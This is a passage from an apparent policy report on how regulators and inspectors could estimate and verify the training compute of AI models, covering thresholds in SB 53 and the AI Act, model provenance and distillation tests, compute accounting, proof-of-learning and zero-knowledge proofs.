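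The omission soon mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face fell outside regulation because the rules relied solely on the 10²⁶ threshold.

Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) instead recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and he considers that reasonable. The framework's definition of a covered developer does not specify whether compute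 used for teacher models or machine-written data counts towards the threshold.

A lower threshold also makes some forensic errors harmless. If an analyst estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 7.5 × 10²⁵, the estimate wrongly places the model above a threshold of 10²⁶ but correctly places it above one of 10²⁵. Under the lower threshold, the same fourfold error could instead misclassify a smaller model, such as one estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ that took only 7.5 × 10²⁴.

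Others doubt that compute should decide which models the law covers. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability as reasoning training spreads. OpenAI's o3 also performs significantly better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same. Under a rule based on ability, an inspector would not need to convert test scores into FLOP.

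One practical reason to keep compute as a first filter is that developers allocate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Epoch AI therefore suggests keeping the compute threshold and adding tests of ability. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on ability may make sense in time, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

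This fall in the compute needed for leading models is a particular problem for international agreements. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal to let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If runs below 10²⁶ FLOP can already produce leading models, smaller clusters may soon be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor many more of them. An estimate that overstates a model's actual compute would still correctly indicate that the model is as capable as those the agreement was meant to control.

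Some newer proposals do not depend on the compute of any single model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January. It also mentions the idea of limiting the percentage of a company's compute that goes into research and development. No one could tell from a finished model whether a company had kept to such a limit, because the percentage also depends on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

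## What other evidence can show which way an estimate errs?

A reference estimate is too high when A × R is larger than W, and too low when A × R is smaller. To tell which, an inspector has to narrow the possible values of these factors. Comparing the model with other models gives evidence about inheritance (R). Evidence about waste (W) comes mostly from data centres and training records, and evidence about methods (A) comes mostly from the age of the developer's recipe.

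### Shared ancestors

A model's weights keep traces of their starting point. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and the random initial weights influence which role each unit takes on during training. There is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models trained from separate random starts, but a fine-tuned copy usually keeps each unit where it was in the original model.

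*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. It pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, then measures how well the two orders agree. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the test can give the exact probability of such strong agreement arising by chance. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

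A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units, without changing what the model computes. A second test first realigns the units by comparing how they respond to the same inputs. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works across different architectures, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

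Both tests require the weights of both models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for an inspector who can only query the models. It checks whether a model's answers match those of a suspected parent more often than the answers of unrelated control models do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that relies on the order of the parent's training data. An outsider can run that test only if the parent's developer discloses part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

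A match shows that two models are related, but an inspector needs dates or training records to tell which came first and how much training each received afterwards. If there is no match, the inspector can rule out as ancestors only the models they compared. They can check every open model, but not weights that another company sold privately or that the developer trained earlier and never released.

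### Traces of a teacher

Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent, because distillation passes on the teacher's outputs rather than its weights. Identifying a model's teacher therefore requires a different kind of test.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, start with a list of candidate teachers and an earlier version of the suspect model. They collect each candidate's answers to a set of questions and measure how well the suspect predicts them. Some answers are easy for any model to predict, so the score counts only the improvement since the earlier version:

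score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

The method treats the candidate whose answers give the highest score as the most likely teacher. Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three known teachers and tested the method on the 19 students that had improved. It chose the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

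Deciding whether the list contains the teacher is harder, and requires a cutoff for how far the best candidate must be ahead of the second. With a cutoff set on other students of the same teachers, 82.9% of these decisions were right. For teachers not used to set the cutoff, the share fell to 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases.

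The method also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, so their models are hard to identify as teachers.

An accusation of distillation needs a known error rate. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, obtained one by training 50 comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checking which group a suspect model resembled. At a significance level of 2%, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. The study was small, with one teacher of 7 billion parameters and students of 3 billion. The method assumes that the teacher's owner has logs of the suspect's queries, and training 100 comparison models would be very expensive for a leading model.

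A teacher's owner can make later detection possible by watermarking the teacher's text, which ties the model's random choices of words to a secret key. Students that learn from the text inherit a faint trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this trace in 1,200 students of one teacher. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, its method detected 79% of the students under the easiest watermark setting and 45% under the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. The trace survived pruning and reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text made it harder to find in the student's outputs. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so this test cannot detect copying from earlier Claude models.

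All these tests start from a particular suspected teacher, as do two others. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, and *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains stand-ins for both models. These tests cannot detect when a developer distils from its own unreleased model, because nobody outside the company knows of the teacher or can query it.

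### Why ruling out inheritance is harder than finding it

To raise the lower bound on final-run compute, an inspector has to show that R is small. That requires a negative test result, which is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer distilled from a watermarked teacher. With the detection rate of 45%, a positive result raises that probability to 99.8%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 36%.

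A positive result doesn't measure R either. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on just 32 examples, and training on so few would save hardly any compute. The inspector learns that the lineage includes another model and that the estimate may therefore be too high for the final run, but not how large the error is.

### Counting chips and hours

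The parameter count can reveal overtraining, but an inspector needs records from outside the model to limit other kinds of waste.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe compute accounting, in which an inspector works out how much computation a developer's chips could have performed and checks what they did. For a training run, this gives a ceiling:

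training compute ≤ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation − verified other uses

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 100 days to train. At peak speed, the chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspector is confident that no training run on these chips exceeds 50% utilisation, the upper bound on training compute falls to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer also proves that it used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to serve customers, the bound falls to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

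Utilisation is the hardest number to choose. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Assuming a high value keeps the ceiling from being too low, but can make an honest developer look suspicious. In the example, 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation accounts for 7.2 million of the 24 million available chip-hours. If the chips reached only 25% when serving customers, that work took 14.4 million chip-hours, and the 50% assumption leaves half of them unexplained. The inspector must also know the number format, which can change the ceiling by a factor of two.

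Power meters can also be used to estimate training compute, because chips use energy for each operation. But the energy per operation varies with the task, the cooling and the chip's clock speed. Metered energy also includes recomputation, so an estimate based on it can be well above 6 × N × D even if the developer is honest.

A developer hiding a training run would try to exaggerate its other work. It could report the same job twice, or submit code containing operations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates, checking the code for padding and rerunning samples of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart point out that rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with secret models and data, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange.

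Undeclared chips are a more serious problem. Another 10,000 of the same chips at a secret site could add 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 100 days, so the ceiling of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer hold. A lower bound would still be valid, because extra chips can only add compute. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for hidden data centres. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because a developer could spread a covert run over many of them. Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, since large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and suppliers and construction workers may know about an undeclared site.

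Compute accounting can also help find a private teacher. Training a large teacher takes many chip-hours, and the developer would have to explain them if the accounts went back far enough. The accounts would not reveal a teacher that another company trained.

### Re-running part of the training

Proof-of-learning checks the developer's own account of a training run. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints and records the code, the settings and the order of the data. An inspector later repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint. The two should match except for small differences caused by rounding on the chips. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²³ FLOP.

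Proof-of-training-data, the scheme by Choi and colleagues described earlier, extends this to show which data produced the model. It requires the advance commitments and also checks whether each checkpoint predicts recently used text unusually well, as a model normally does just after training on it.

If the whole record passes the inspector's checks, the inspector knows both N and D and can calculate 6 × N × D without estimating W, A or R. The training data can also reveal inheritance. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to trace a sample of it to the source and, for machine-written text, to hand over the program that generated it. This could reveal a private teacher that tests on the finished model would miss.

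Under a compute limit, a dishonest developer wants its record to understate its training. Besides the false starting points and invented examples described earlier, it could use malicious code that loads stored results from the data while appearing to calculate them. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an open research problem. One defence they propose is requiring the code to follow the normal structure of training, in which weights change only through gradients, the calculated directions that reduce the loss.

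Random checks are good at detecting widespread cheating. If 1% of a million training steps are false, checking 1,000 steps at random has only about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But if a single step replaces the weights with ones from a hidden run, 1,000 checks have only a 0.1% chance of including it. An inspector who can see the checkpoints should also examine the largest changes in the weights between them.

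### Zero-knowledge proofs

Developers may refuse to show an inspector their weights, data and code. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove cryptographically that a computation followed its stated description without revealing the private inputs. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computation than the original work.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. They describe proof-of-learning as needing little computation by comparison, but it gives only statistical assurance.

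Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full training of a language model too computationally demanding, so they prove the trained model's loss instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token passage takes 131 seconds. The proof does not show how much compute training used, but it could let an inspector verify the model's loss on the same text used to test the reference models, without access to the weights.

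In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a more ambitious plan in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Developers would publish cryptographic fingerprints of the architecture, data and starting weights before training, and of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would independently record the traffic between machines. The auditor would choose training steps at random, and the developer would have to prove only those. Each proof would include a running total of FLOP, with a ceiling the developer had declared in advance.

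An auditor is more likely to catch a large understatement than a small one. If a developer uses ten times as much data as it declared, 90% of checks on the data fail, so two checks give a 99% chance of catching the understatement. If it uses only 20% more than it declared, a sixth of the checks fail, and the auditor needs 26 checks for the same chance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the scheme to add about 2–10% to the cost of training, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for the design at a useful scale. The plan also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which many leading developers may use. It doesn't yet establish where the starting weights came from, either.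 A developer that began with someone else's trained model could start the running total at zero, and the total would then be correct for its final run but far too low for lineage compute.

### Dating the methods

No test of a finished model measures A directly, but an inspector can estimate how old the developer's methods are. They can't be newer than the model's release. The architecture may include features that other developers first published in a particular year, and the model's knowledge of recent events shows that at least some of its training happened after them. If the reference models' methods are at most a year older than the developer's, sixfold yearly progress implies that A is at most about 6. This assumes that the developer had no unpublished methods well ahead of everyone else's.

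Comparing a model with the newest models of known compute is better than comparing it with older ones, because the analyst has to guess at less of the progress made in between. Even a partial disclosure helps, such as a ceiling on one model's compute. If an analyst's estimate for that model was three times the ceiling, the analyst should expect to overestimate other models built with the same recipe by a similar factor.

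An inspector with access to the training code could measure A more directly. The inspector would train small models with the developer's recipe and with the reference models' recipe, then compare the compute each recipe needed to reach the same loss. If the reference recipe took 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the developer's took 10²⁰, A would be 4 at that scale. The saving might be larger or smaller in the full run. Improvements in reinforcement learning would need a separate comparison based on test scores.

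### A worked case

Suppose the legal limit on final-run compute is 10²⁵ FLOP and a model's reference estimate is 2 × 10²⁵. The inspector believes W is between 1 and 6, and A × R is between 1 and 40. Within these ranges, compute is lowest with the least waste and the greatest savings, at 2 × 10²⁵ × 1/40 = 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and highest with the most waste and no savings, at 2 × 10²⁵ × 6 = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

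The inspector then checks for inheritance. Ancestry tests find no match among open models, distillation tests find no known teacher, and the training records show no private teacher. The inspector sets R to 1, which leaves A between 1 and 6. Finally, compute accounting gives the hardware ceiling of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier example.

| Evidence | Lowest final-run compute (FLOP) | Highest final-run compute (FLOP) |
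|---|---|---|
| Reference estimate alone | 5 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Inheritance ruled out | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Hardware ceiling added | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

The evidence has narrowed the range from a factor of 240 to a factor of 9, but the limit still lies inside it, so the developer may have used anywhere from a third of the permitted compute to three times as much. The range also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the inspector missed some inheritance and a 5% chance that A exceeds 6, the chance that the lower bound is too high could be up to 10%.

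The estimate therefore cannot prove that the developer committed a violation or that it did not. Without further evidence, A × R could be as high as 40, so proving a violation would require a reference estimate above 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ruling out inheritance lowers that figure to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still three times the estimate in this case. Because W could be as high as 6, clearing the developer would require a reference estimate below about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

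It is still a good reason to inspect. Suppose W and A are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. Given the hardware ceiling, the probability that the developer exceeded the limit is then about 73%. That is weak support for a penalty, but an inspection would harm an innocent developer much less than a penalty would.

The inspection should look for evidence that would move one end of the range to or past the limit of 10²⁵. The lower bound would rise to the limit if the token count showed that overtraining alone made W at least 3, or if small training runs showed that A was at most 2. The upper bound would fall to the limit if the developer could show that other work used about 77% of its chip-hours. A complete training record could settle the question without any of these steps if re-running the training confirmed it.

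When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular model or site more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown of the chips. An agreement can treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do, so the inspector doesn't have to prove how much compute the model took.
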